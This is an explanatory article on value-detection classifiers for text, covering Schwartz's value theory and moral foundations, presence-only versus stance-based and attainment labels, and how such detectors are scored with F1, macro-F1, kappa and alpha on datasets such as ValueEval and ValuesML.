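# Detecting values in text: presence-only and stance-based classifiers, and how to validate them

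## Values, text classifiers and the scores used to judge them

A value detector is a program that takes a text and outputs the human values it expresses, such as tradition, security or achievement. A presence-only detector marks only whether a value comes up. A stance-based detector also marks whether the text supports the value, opposes it or takes no side. Both are text classifiers, like spam filters, and both depend on a prior theory of which values there are.

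### What psychologists mean by a value

Psychologists use "values" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean broad goals that people treat as worth pursuing across situations. In *Basic Human Values*, Shalom Schwartz lists five features of values: they are beliefs tied to emotion; they refer to desirable goals; they reach beyond any particular action or situation; they serve as standards for judging actions, people and policies; and each person ranks them by importance. The third feature separates values, such as wanting one's country to be safe, from attitudes, such as wanting a border closed. On this theory, people everywhere recognise the same basic values and differ mainly in how much weight they give each, so one sentence that mentions security is weak evidence that its author puts security first.

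Schwartz derives ten basic values from the biological needs of individuals, the demands of getting along with others, and the survival of groups. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen. The table gives both versions.

| Basic value | Goal | Values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
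| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face (protecting one's public image) |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Security–personal, security–societal |
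| Conformity | Restraint where acting freely would upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

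The rows roughly follow the order of a circle, so the last row is a neighbour of the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, people who pursue achievement often gain power too, and tradition and conformity both involve submitting to outside expectations. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, and pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping others. Schwartz summarises the circle in two dimensions. One contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). The other contrasts openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. However, Schwartz and colleagues note that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so a value does not always conflict most with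 the one directly opposite it.

The boundaries are approximate as well. From the start, Schwartz described the circle as a continuum and called his own division of it arbitrary. Finer divisions can still be useful. In one study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, which Schwartz and colleagues cite, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security did not predict it. A detector with a single "security" label would not distinguish the two. But there is more than one way to group the finer values back into the coarser ones. Humility was derived from questionnaire items that originally measured tradition, yet a large dataset of values in political text places it under conformity when reducing nineteen values to ten.

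The 2012 study tested the nineteen separate values on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, gave a revised questionnaire to 53,472 people and found that it measured fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a Chinese version to 9,590 people and recovered all nineteen. This is respectable support for a theory in psychology, but it all comes from questionnaires, in which people rate how much a described person resembles them. Surveys can't settle whether one sentence from a newspaper carries enough information to tell benevolence–caring from benevolence–dependability.

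The other framework common in text analysis is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists its five original foundations as pairs of a virtue and a vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Using data from 25 populations, *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues) splits the original fairness foundation into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (each person gets a share that matches their contribution).

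The two frameworks overlap but are not interchangeable. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the political dataset just mentioned, describes Schwartz's values as abstract goals and moral foundations as intuitions that perceived wrongs typically trigger. A speech about betrayal is well suited to analysis with moral foundations, but one about ambition, pleasure or adventure may express many of Schwartz's values without making any moral claim.

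### From a sentence to a set of labels

A typical detector works in three steps. First an encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns text into numbers, converts the sentence *s* into a vector *h(s)*, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller standard version of BERT. Next, for each value *k*, the program multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds a constant, which gives a score *z<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h(s)* + *b<sub>k</sub>*. Finally it squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

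*p<sub>k</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup>)

A score of zero becomes a probability of 0.5, a large positive score becomes a probability close to 1, and a large negative score becomes one close to 0. Training adjusts the weights on labelled sentences so that *p<sub>k</sub>* rises where annotators marked value *k* and falls on the rest. Yeste and Rosso (2026) use this design in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, with nineteen probabilities for every sentence.

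Those nineteen probabilities need not add up to 1. Value detection is usually multi-label classification, in which each value gets its own yes-or-no question and a text may get one yes, several, or none. If a classifier instead sorts each news story into exactly one section, a higher probability for "sport" leaves less for "politics" and the other sections. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, a public competition for detecting values in short arguments, includes an argument that schools should allow prayer if a student wants to pray and it does not interfere with classes. A classifier limited to one value per text would miss at least three of the four values in the human labels for this argument, which are self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, tradition, and universalism–concern.

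The user converts a detector's probabilities into labels by picking a threshold, the probability above which the output counts as a yes. Suppose a detector gives a sentence about a village festival 0.81 for tradition, 0.46 for benevolence and 0.07 for power. A threshold of 0.5 labels the sentence as expressing tradition only, while a threshold of 0.4 adds benevolence. Lowering a threshold can only add positive labels, so the detector finds more of the true cases and usually raises more false alarms.

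The usual threshold of 0.5 is not necessarily the best one, particularly for rare values, for which a model may seldom produce high probabilities. Yeste and Rosso compared it with a separate threshold for each label. They tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set (texts held back from training) and kept the one that found the most true cases while at least 40% of the positive labels were correct. On broad groups of values, the tuned thresholds raised their plain model's score from 0.41 to 0.43 for the pair social focus and personal focus, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 for openness to change and conservation. The paper's abstract attributes a much larger rise, to 0.57, to threshold tuning, but that score came from models that also had extra input features, such as word lists. A threshold that fits the validation set too closely can give worse results on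 new texts, and that risk is greatest where there are few true cases.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers judge a detector by comparing its output with reference labels, which people assigned to the same texts. For example, people might label 10 of 100 texts as expressing tradition, and the detector might flag 12 texts, 6 of them correctly.

| | Expresses tradition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
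| Detector outputs yes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Detector outputs no | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts the detector gets right, which here is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. A program that always outputs no would also get 90 of the 100 texts right. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the value being detected is rare, and most values are rare in most texts.

Precision and recall ignore the 84 easy cases. Precision is the share of the detector's positive labels that are right: 6 / 12 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds: 6 / 10 = 0.60. Either is easy to inflate alone. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the single most blatant text probably has perfect precision. F1 combines them through the harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

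F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The detector that always outputs no finds none of the true cases, so its F1 is 0 by the usual convention. One that always outputs yes has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.18.

F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on prevalence, the share of texts that carry the label. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on scoring language models that act as judges, emphasizes this problem. Suppose the same detector were run on 100 texts, 50 of which expressed tradition, and it still caught 60% of true cases and wrongly flagged one in fifteen of the others. Its precision would rise to 0.90 and its F1 to 0.72, even though the detector had not improved. One baseline in the Touché competition assigned every value to every argument, and it scored an F1 of 0.51 on personal security and 0.03 on hedonism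 because personal security was far more common. An F1 of 0.5 may therefore be poor for a common value but impressive for a rare one.

A classifier for nineteen values has nineteen F1 scores, and macro-F1 is their plain average, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. Yeste and Rosso chose it because an average weighted by frequency would mostly reflect the few values that turn up often. Macro-F1 can still hide large differences between values. The winning system in the Touché competition scored 0.84 on universalism–nature and 0.19 on humility.

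In multi-label work, macro-F1 usually averages over the values, with F1 computed on the yes labels of each. For a single value, it can instead average over the yes and no classes. In the tradition example, F1 is 0.55 for yes and 0.94 for no, so macro-F1 over the two classes is 0.74. This is well above 0.55, even though the detector and the hundred texts are the same.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use two different formulas for macro F1. The first computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The second averages precision and recall over the classes and then computes F1 from those two averages. The second is never lower than the first and can be higher by as much as 0.5. A small difference of this kind seems to appear in the Touché results, where the winner's twenty separate scores average 0.54 but its overall leaderboard score is 0.56.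 Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, complains that researchers often choose a metric with little argument and do not make clear what they expect of a "macro" score. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the formula, the classes and the prevalence match, and often at least one of them does not.

### Agreement beyond chance

The reference labels come from human annotators, who disagree about values. Raw agreement between annotators has the same flaw as accuracy. Two annotators who each mark tradition in a random tenth of texts will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave most texts unmarked.

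Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies to two annotators and compares the agreement they reached, *P<sub>o</sub>*, with the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each uses each label, *P<sub>e</sub>*:

κ = (*P<sub>o</sub>* − *P<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *P<sub>e</sub>*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The same formula works when one of the two annotators is replaced by a detector. In the tradition example, observed agreement is 0.90. Expected agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 for yes plus 0.88 × 0.90 for no, or 0.804, so kappa is about 0.49. For the program that always outputs no, observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

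Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, even when some didn't label every text. It is calculated from disagreement as α = 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>* / *D<sub>e</sub>*, where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha scores are interpreted the same way as kappa scores. Scharfbillig and colleagues used kappa for pairs of annotators and alpha for whole language groups, and they cite 0.667 as the usual minimum for alpha. This minimum is a convention, and it is hard to meet for labels as open to interpretation as values.

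### Who uses value detectors

Social scientists want to know which values politicians and journalists appeal to, but reading enough text by hand is slow. Scharfbillig and colleagues built a dataset of 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages, coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It took 66 expert annotators and almost a year. A detector trained on such labels can process millions more sentences, so researchers can track how a party's appeals to security or tradition change over several elections. Other researchers apply detectors to online communities to compare which values members of different forums stress or neglect.

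A newer group of users studies language models. Because these models now produce so much public text, Yeste and Rosso suggest using detectors as a lightweight check on which values a model's writing tends to emphasize or omit. An auditor might ask two models the same thousand questions about family life, run a detector over the answers, and compare how often each model's answers invoke tradition.

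## Three questions about a text: present, supported, fulfilled

Counting how often two models mention tradition does not show whether either model's answers favour it, because the count includes answers that praise old customs, mock them or merely report their decline. Separating these takes more than one kind of label, and published labelling schemes use similar-sounding labels for quite different things.

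Presence-only detectors record whether a value is present in a text, and stance-based detectors also record the text's stance, which is whether it supports or opposes the value. A third property, attainment, is whether the text describes the value as fulfilled or thwarted, regardless of whether the writer approves. All three are easy to confuse with sentiment, which is whether the tone is positive or negative.

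### Five sentences about a festival

The table applies the four kinds of label to invented sentences about tradition. The attainment column follows the rules of the ValuesML corpus, the nine-language political dataset, whose annotators mark each value as attained, constrained or undecided.

| Sentence | Tradition present? | Stance toward tradition | Attainment of tradition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
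| "We must keep the old festival alive" | Yes | Supports | Attained | Positive |
| "Nobody keeps the festival any more, and that is a loss" | Yes | Supports | Constrained | Negative |
| "Good riddance to the old festival" | Yes | Opposes | Constrained | Negative |
| "Sadly the festival still drags on" | Yes | Opposes | Attained | Negative |
| "The festival began in 1890" | Yes, on a broad reading | Neutral | Undecided, or no label | Neither |

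The writer who calls the festival's end a loss and the writer who says "good riddance" both think the custom has died out, but they disagree about whether that is good. A scheme that records only attainment gives their sentences the same label, and so does a sentiment classifier. The first four rows cover every combination of stance (support or opposition) and attainment (attained or constrained), so attainment does not determine stance.

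The sentence about 1890 is a borderline case even for presence. It refers to a traditional event, which is enough for a detector that flags any reference to a value. Under the stricter ValuesML guidelines, annotators should not label a sentence because of a single word, and should accept that some sentences only describe things and express no value. An annotator following them would probably leave this one unlabeled.

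### Attained and constrained

*Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock et al., 2024), the guidelines for ValuesML, defines a value as attained when the scenario in a sentence helps to fulfil it. Security is attained if something becomes safer or healthier, and constrained if something threatens safety or health. Tense makes no difference, so an announced plan to save money counts as attained before anyone has saved any. The guidelines also label appeals such as "We need to do more to protect the environment" as attained, in this case for universalism–nature, because they treat a request for a value as helping to fulfil it. They reserve "undecided" for cases such as a bare wish, where the text doesn't indicate whether anyone will act on it.

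The label "attained" is broader than it sounds. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, a competition built on the corpus, applies it to a value that "is or should be attained". A report that a festival is thriving therefore gets the same label as a plea to save it from collapse, although the plea implies that the festival is in trouble. The label mostly describes the state of the world, but it also captures some of the writer's stance.

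Annotators also have to take the text at face value. If a sentence claims that vitamin C prevents COVID infection, the label is personal security (attained), even though the claim is false. The wording can change the value as well as its attainment. The guidelines label a sentence about an association that opposes abortion and promotes the value of life as tradition (attained). If the sentence instead stresses that the association makes abortion difficult for women to get, the label becomes universalism–concern (constrained).

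Scharfbillig and colleagues considered having annotators mark whether a text frames a value positively or negatively, which is a more obvious scheme. They rejected it after a pilot, which they mention in a footnote without figures, because attainment was the more informative distinction. They add that attainment fits Schwartz's theory, which treats values as desirable end states. Their choice makes sense for political text. If nearly everyone regards safety as desirable, few manifestos will oppose it, and a positive/negative label would almost always be positive. Parties do disagree about whether safety is improving or under threat.

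In the finished corpus, annotators marked values as attained more often than constrained, but security was an exception. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that this is because political texts often invoke security by describing risks and violations. The exception is more striking because the guidelines favour "attained" in ambiguous cases, which should have reduced the number of "constrained" labels.

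This exception shows why reading "constrained" as "opposed" is a mistake. The guidelines label "The attacks have taken a threatening turn for society" as societal security, constrained. An analyst who scored every such label as opposition would conclude that a newspaper covering terrorism is hostile to security. A manifesto that listed threats to the country to justify hiring more police would look more hostile with every threat it added, although its writers probably care a great deal about security.

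Reading "attained" as "supported" is also a mistake. The guidelines give the example of a statement that people in the early twentieth century took it for granted that white people stood at the top of a human hierarchy. Its label is power–dominance, attained, because the hierarchy fulfilled that value for white people, but a historian appalled by the hierarchy could have written the same sentence. The guidelines explicitly tell annotators to label the values in the text, not those of its author.

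### Schemes that mix the questions

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, set out to measure both presence and stance in more than 11,000 Reddit forums. They trained their stance model on an existing dataset, ValueNet, and tested it against labels from human annotators. The annotators' instructions include "I never went to church" as an example of a sentence that expresses tradition and is negative toward it. Counting tradition as present is sensible, since a text can bring up a value by describing a breach of it. The negative label is more doubtful, because the sentence records only what somebody did, and its writer could be a contented atheist or a believer who grew up far from any church.

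The example follows from how the instructions define the labels. A text is positive if it expresses the value positively or describes a situation in which the value is maintained. It is negative if it expresses the value negatively or describes people disregarding or breaking it. Under these conditions, "We must keep the old festival alive" and "Good riddance to the old festival" each qualify for one label, but two of the other sentences qualify for both. "Nobody keeps the festival any more, and that is a loss" is positive about a custom that people have abandoned, and "Sadly the festival still drags on" is negative about one that they still keep. The instructions do not rank the conditions, so two careful annotators could give different answers without either making a mistake.

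The same confusion affects how to read the study's results. The model labelled a comment about a police report, in which a man had beaten his then girlfriend, as negative toward conformity. The man broke a norm against harming people, but nothing in the comment suggests that its writer objects to that norm. At the level of whole forums, Borenstein and colleagues found that r/atheism and r/religion both express tradition and have a negative stance toward it. Many people on r/religion may criticise religious customs, but posts by believers who regret that others neglect those customs could also lower the score, as could classification errors, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

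Research on moral foundations uses a different pair of labels, virtue and vice, which are easy to mistake for support and opposition. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had annotators label 3,000 tweets and treat each virtue and its vice, such as care and harm, as separate categories, because a tweet condemning harm does not necessarily express care. One of their English examples tells supporters of gun control to hurt themselves. Another reads "No one should suffer just because they're different". Both are labeled "harm", though the first writer wishes for harm and the second condemns it.

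A vice label can even indicate support for the foundation. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, describe virtues as prescriptive concerns (what people should do) and vices as prohibitive ones (what people should not do). On this account, someone who objects to cruelty is defending care, just as someone who praises kindness is.

There is also some evidence that the labels track how people treat each other. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) presents a system that gives separate scores for whether a text advocates or opposes something and whether it portrays that thing as helpful or harmful. In a large collection of tweets that people had labelled with virtues and vices, the system found things portrayed as harmful most often in tweets labelled "harm", and things portrayed as helpful most often in tweets labelled "care".

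Scharfbillig and colleagues compare their attained/constrained labels to virtue and vice. The comparison is reasonable but not exact. "No one should suffer just because they're different" has a vice label in *MFTCXplain*, but it would probably be labeled attained under the ValuesML guidelines, where appeals count as attained.

Some researchers merge each virtue with its vice. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) does this to train classifiers that detect only whether a foundation is present. In one of its examples, two annotators labelled a tweet "harm" and a third labelled it "care" and "fairness". After the merge, the tweet's labels are care and fairness. The merged labels no longer show whether the tweet was about kindness or cruelty. No information about stance is lost, because the original labels never recorded it.

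The labels in ValuePrism come closest in name to stance, since they include "supports" and "opposes". Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built this dataset in *Value Kaleidoscope* by having GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations written by people, and mark whether each one supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on context. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the action, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant.

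The ValuePrism label describes how a value bears on an action, so it can differ from the text's stance on that value. For example, someone might write, "I lied to spare my friend's feelings, and I'm ashamed, because honesty matters to me." The correct ValuePrism label for honesty is "opposes", because honesty counts against the lie, but the text supports honesty. Anyone who read the label as a stance would wrongly report that the writer is against honesty. The scheme suits its purpose, which is to show how values conflict when people make decisions, but it shouldn't be used to find out what a writer favours.

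### Two meanings of neutral

"Neutral" can describe a text that brings up a value without taking a side, such as the sentence about 1890. Some datasets also use it for texts that have nothing to do with the value, such as a bus timetable. "Unrelated" would be a clearer label for those. The study by Borenstein and colleagues uses one option for both texts with no clear stance and texts in which the presence model had wrongly detected the value.

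Counts are hard to interpret when "neutral" includes unrelated answers. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 answers and finds that 90 support tradition, 30 oppose it and 880 are neutral. Tradition might come up in anywhere from 120 to all 1,000 answers, and we can't tell how many from these totals. Supporting answers outnumber opposing ones by 60, which is half of the answers that mention tradition if there are 120 of them, but only 6% if there are 1,000.

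The format of the 2024 Touché competition avoids this. Each value has one column for attained and one for constrained. Zeros in both columns mean that the sentence does not refer to the value, and 0.5 in both means that it does, but in an unclear direction. The "either" label in ValuePrism has a different meaning. It applies to a relevant value that could count for or against the action.

Even when a text is on topic, the absence of a stance is weak evidence that its author is neutral. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, asked annotators whether the writers of more than 4,000 tweets were for or against one of five targets, such as atheism or the legalisation of abortion. Annotators could choose "neutral" only if the tweet gave evidence of neutrality, for example by crediting Hillary Clinton with both strengths and weaknesses. If the tweet gave no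 clue to the writer's position, they chose a separate option. They used "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the tweets, and the researchers merged the two options into "neither".

If 70% of a language model's answers are neutral on tradition, those answers might carefully weigh both sides, or they might only list dates.

### Stance and sentiment

Running an existing sentiment classifier and treating positive texts as supportive can give the wrong stance. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", which is positive in sentiment but negative in its stance toward Trump. A text can also take a stance without expressing sentiment, such as a tweet in *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) that is neutral in tone but against legalising abortion.

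Mohammad and colleagues measured how well sentiment could predict stance if every sentiment label were correct. They had people label the same tweets for sentiment, then used those labels to predict stance. For each target, they treated positive tweets as favourable and negative ones as opposed, or the reverse, whichever worked better. They scored the predictions by averaging F1 for the "favour" and "against" classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

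| Method | Average over five targets | Climate change only |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the target's most common stance | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| Perfect knowledge of sentiment | 53.1 | 34.3 |
| Simple classifier trained on words and letter sequences | 58.0 | 42.4 |

*Stance Detection on Social Media* calls sentiment and stance "orthogonal", which is too strong, because on average perfect sentiment labels predict stance clearly better than guessing. But a simple classifier did better than those labels, and on climate change the labels did worse than always giving the same answer. A real sentiment classifier makes mistakes, so it would normally do worse still.

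This is partly because stance, unlike sentiment in this sense, depends on the target. Mohammad and colleagues point out that a tweet in favour of legalising abortion is "against" when the target is the pro-life movement, even though it is the same tweet. The same is true of values. A text that welcomes the end of an old custom may oppose tradition and support self-direction.

Writers also seldom name the values that are the targets of their stance. About 67% of the abortion tweets did not contain "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice", and annotators worked out the stance from mentions of things like women's rights. None of the festival sentences contains the word "tradition". A sentiment classifier might correctly find that a writer is unhappy, but somebody still has to work out whether the writer is unhappy about the custom or about its disappearance.

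### What a presence count loses, and when it is enough

Suppose that two language models each answer 1,000 questions, and each mentions tradition in 400 answers. Model A supports tradition in 300 of them and opposes it in 100. Model B does the reverse. A presence-only detector that made no mistakes would report 40% for both, and an auditor might conclude that they treat tradition alike. Net stance, the balance of support among the answers that mention the value, separates them:

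net stance = (supporting − opposing) / answers that mention the value

This is (300 − 100) / 400 = +0.5 for model A and (100 − 300) / 400 = −0.5 for model B. Better presence detection would not reveal the difference, because the presence labels are already perfect.

The Reddit forums where Borenstein and colleagues found tradition most strongly expressed include r/religion, r/AskAPriest and r/atheism. These communities do talk about tradition, but it would be absurd to call them all traditional.

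Net stance loses information too. A third model with 200 supporting answers, 200 neutral ones and none opposed would also score +0.5, although it never criticises tradition and model A does so 100 times. Reporting the separate counts alongside the net figure is safer. Stance also leaves out attainment. Two models could support tradition equally often while one describes customs as flourishing and the other as dying, which would give readers very different ideas of the society they live in.

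When a claim is about attention, the right question is whether a value is present. A researcher might want to know how much of the news touches on security, or which values never appear in a model's answers. Someone who wants to find and read passages about tradition in a large archive needs a detector that picks up both praise and criticism. Mentions also matter, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues argue, because once a text has connected an issue with a value, the value is salient to the reader, even if a later passage casts doubt on the connection.

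Detecting presence can also be enough when nearly all mentions of a value support it. If 395 of a model's 400 mentions of security are supportive, the number of mentions is a close estimate of the number of supportive ones, and a stance classifier that mislabels one mention in ten would introduce more errors than it corrects. Researchers first need to read a sample of the texts to check that the mentions are this one-sided. Assuming so would be unwise for tradition, which many people oppose.

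## How presence-only detectors work

A presence-only detector can be as simple as a list of words. Most detectors in published research are fine-tuned encoders, and some are general-purpose language models prompted to answer whether a value is present. All of these detectors output a yes or no for each value, so researchers can test them on the same labelled texts.

### Word lists

A word-list detector has a list of words for each value and reports that value as present whenever a text contains a word from the list. Methods Hub's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026), a tutorial for social scientists, demonstrates one with a dictionary that Ponizovskiy and colleagues developed for Schwartz's ten original values. Its English words for achievement include "accomplish", "advancement" and "advantage", and by default a single match is enough for the detector to report the value.

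The tutorial's output shows how this goes wrong. The detector labels "affirmative action helps with employment equity" as self-direction and achievement. It also labels a sentence that calls affirmative action discriminatory as self-direction. The two sentences share only the words "affirmative action", so the match is probably "action", which here is part of a policy's name. The detector finds no value in a sentence about people who forgo proven cures and often die, which is plainly about health but contains no listed word.

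On 1,576 arguments from the 2023 Touché competition, the word list had a macro-F1 of 0.30, while an always-yes program, which assigned every value to every argument, had 0.35. Always answering yes earns a higher F1 when a value is common, and the word list beat that program on the four rarest values (hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power). For security, 81% of the word list's positive labels were right, but it found only 18% of the true cases. Methods Hub advises against using any classifier for real analyses if it can't beat the always-yes program. That rule is sensible for measuring how common a value is, but a word list can still help someone who just wants some passages about security to read. It is fast, needs no training data, and makes it easy to check which word produced a label.

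### One sentence through an encoder

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on 44,758 sentences from the ValuesML corpus in English translation. Here is how such a detector handles "We need to do more to protect the environment", with invented probabilities:

1. A tokenizer splits the sentence into words and pieces of words.
2. DeBERTa converts them into a vector. Each word's contribution depends on the words around it, so "environment" next to "protect" has a different effect from "environment" in "a hostile work environment".
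3. The classifier computes a score for each of the nineteen values and converts it into a probability. Universalism–nature gets 0.62, societal security gets 0.34, and everything else is below 0.10.
4. A threshold of 0.5 leaves one label, universalism–nature, which matches the annotation guidelines. A threshold of 0.30 would add societal security, a false alarm.

The classifier's weights come from training, which tries to minimise a quantity called binary cross-entropy. For one sentence it is

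loss = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*y<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>* + (1 − *y<sub>k</sub>*) log(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)]

where *y<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if annotators marked value *k* and 0 if they did not. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is just *p<sub>k</sub>* − *y<sub>k</sub>*. In the example that is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 for universalism–nature and 0.34 − 0 = +0.34 for societal security, so the next update raises the score for universalism–nature and lowers the one for societal security. Only 107 of the training sentences express humility. The other 44,651 all push its score down, which is why rare values seldom get high probabilities.

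This helps to explain why the usual threshold of 0.5 does badly. Yeste and Rosso's plain model had a macro-F1 of 0.281 at 0.5 and 0.311 at 0.30. The reason is simple arithmetic. For one value, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct positive labels / (all positive labels + all true cases)

Flagging one more sentence with probability *p* of being a true case adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. A detector with an F1 of 0.3 gains from flagging any sentence with a probability above 0.15, if its probabilities are accurate. Lowering the threshold also flags more sentences, so a threshold that is good for F1 can still distort counts.

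### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no training on labelled sentences, because the user describes the values in ordinary language. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, separately for each of twenty values. In each prompt, they gave the model a description of the value and the argument, and asked it a yes-or-no question: does the argument's premise resort to that value? They ran each prompt five times and took the majority answer, so each argument required a hundred runs.

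Yeste and Rosso used a design that takes less compute. They put all nineteen definitions into one prompt, sometimes with up to twenty labelled examples, and asked the model to list the values that apply. The list has no probabilities, so a user who wants fewer false alarms can't adjust a threshold and has to reword the prompt and test it again.

Prompting can also be combined with training. With the prompt alone, Llama 2 had a macro-F1 of 0.19, worse than answering yes to everything (0.26). After fine-tuning with the same prompt, it reached 0.53. The low starting score is weak evidence of how newer models would perform. Part of the gain probably came from learning what this dataset's annotators counted as a value being present, which a one-sentence definition doesn't convey.

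### ValueEval'23 and its misleading "stance" field

All these Llama 2 scores come from ValueEval'23, the dataset used in the 2023 competition. It has 9,324 short arguments, most of them written by crowdworkers on controversial topics. The rest come from sources such as an EU consultation platform, an Indian debating website, *The New York Times* and an Islamic religious text. Three crowdworkers answered yes or no for each of 54 narrow values, such as "have a safe country". The researchers combined their answers and grouped the narrow values into twenty categories, Schwartz's nineteen plus "universalism: objectivity". The resulting labels are binary and show only whether an argument resorts to a value.

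Each argument in the dataset has a premise, a conclusion and a field called "stance", which records whether the premise supports the conclusion ("in favor of") or opposes it ("against"). The field does not record stance toward a value. For example, one argument has the conclusion that we should end the use of economic sanctions and the premise that sanctions provide security and fair treatment. Its stance is "against", and its values are societal security and universalism–concern. The writer favours security and therefore opposes ending sanctions, but combining the stance field with the value labels would record the writer as an opponent of security. Of the 9,324 arguments, 4,148 have the stance "against".

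*SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 39 teams. The winners averaged the predictions of twelve encoders and scored 0.56. The runners-up used one large DeBERTa model with a threshold of 0.2 for every value and scored 0.55. A plain BERT model scored 0.42. The official score is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, the higher-scoring of the two macro-F1 formulas.

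The detectors did worse on text from sources that weren't in the training data. The best score was 0.40 on the religious text and 0.34 on the newspaper. These still beat the always-yes program's 0.13 and 0.15, so the models had learned something that applies to new sources. But a score on debate arguments is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on news, let alone on a chatbot's answers.

### Why scores fell in 2024

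The 2024 competition used the ValuesML corpus, split into 74,231 sentences. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024), in *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)*, call the task much harder than the previous year's. The table compares macro-F1 scores for presence detection in the two years.

| System | 2023 arguments | 2024 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned BERT baseline | 0.42 | 0.24 |
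| Prompted model, no examples | 0.19 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.25 (GPT-4o) |
| Always yes | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Random | not reported | 0.06 |

Sparser labels could account for the whole fall in scores from 2023 to 2024, so the fall doesn't show that detectors got worse. On average, a value applies to 15% of the 2023 test arguments but only 3% of the 2024 test sentences, which is why the always-yes score fell from 0.26 to 0.06. The 2023 winner had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.62. If every value were equally common, it would have wrongly flagged about 10.5% of the texts without a given value. With the same recall and false-alarm rate at a prevalence of 3%, its precision would drop to about 0.16 and its F1 to 0.25. The 2024 winner must therefore have been far better at avoiding false alarms.

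Another difficulty is that about half of the 2024 sentences have no value. Only 18 of the 9,324 arguments in 2023 had none, since people who argue for something usually appeal to some good. The rarest value, humility, applies to just 31 of the 14,569 test sentences, yet it counts for a nineteenth of the macro-F1.

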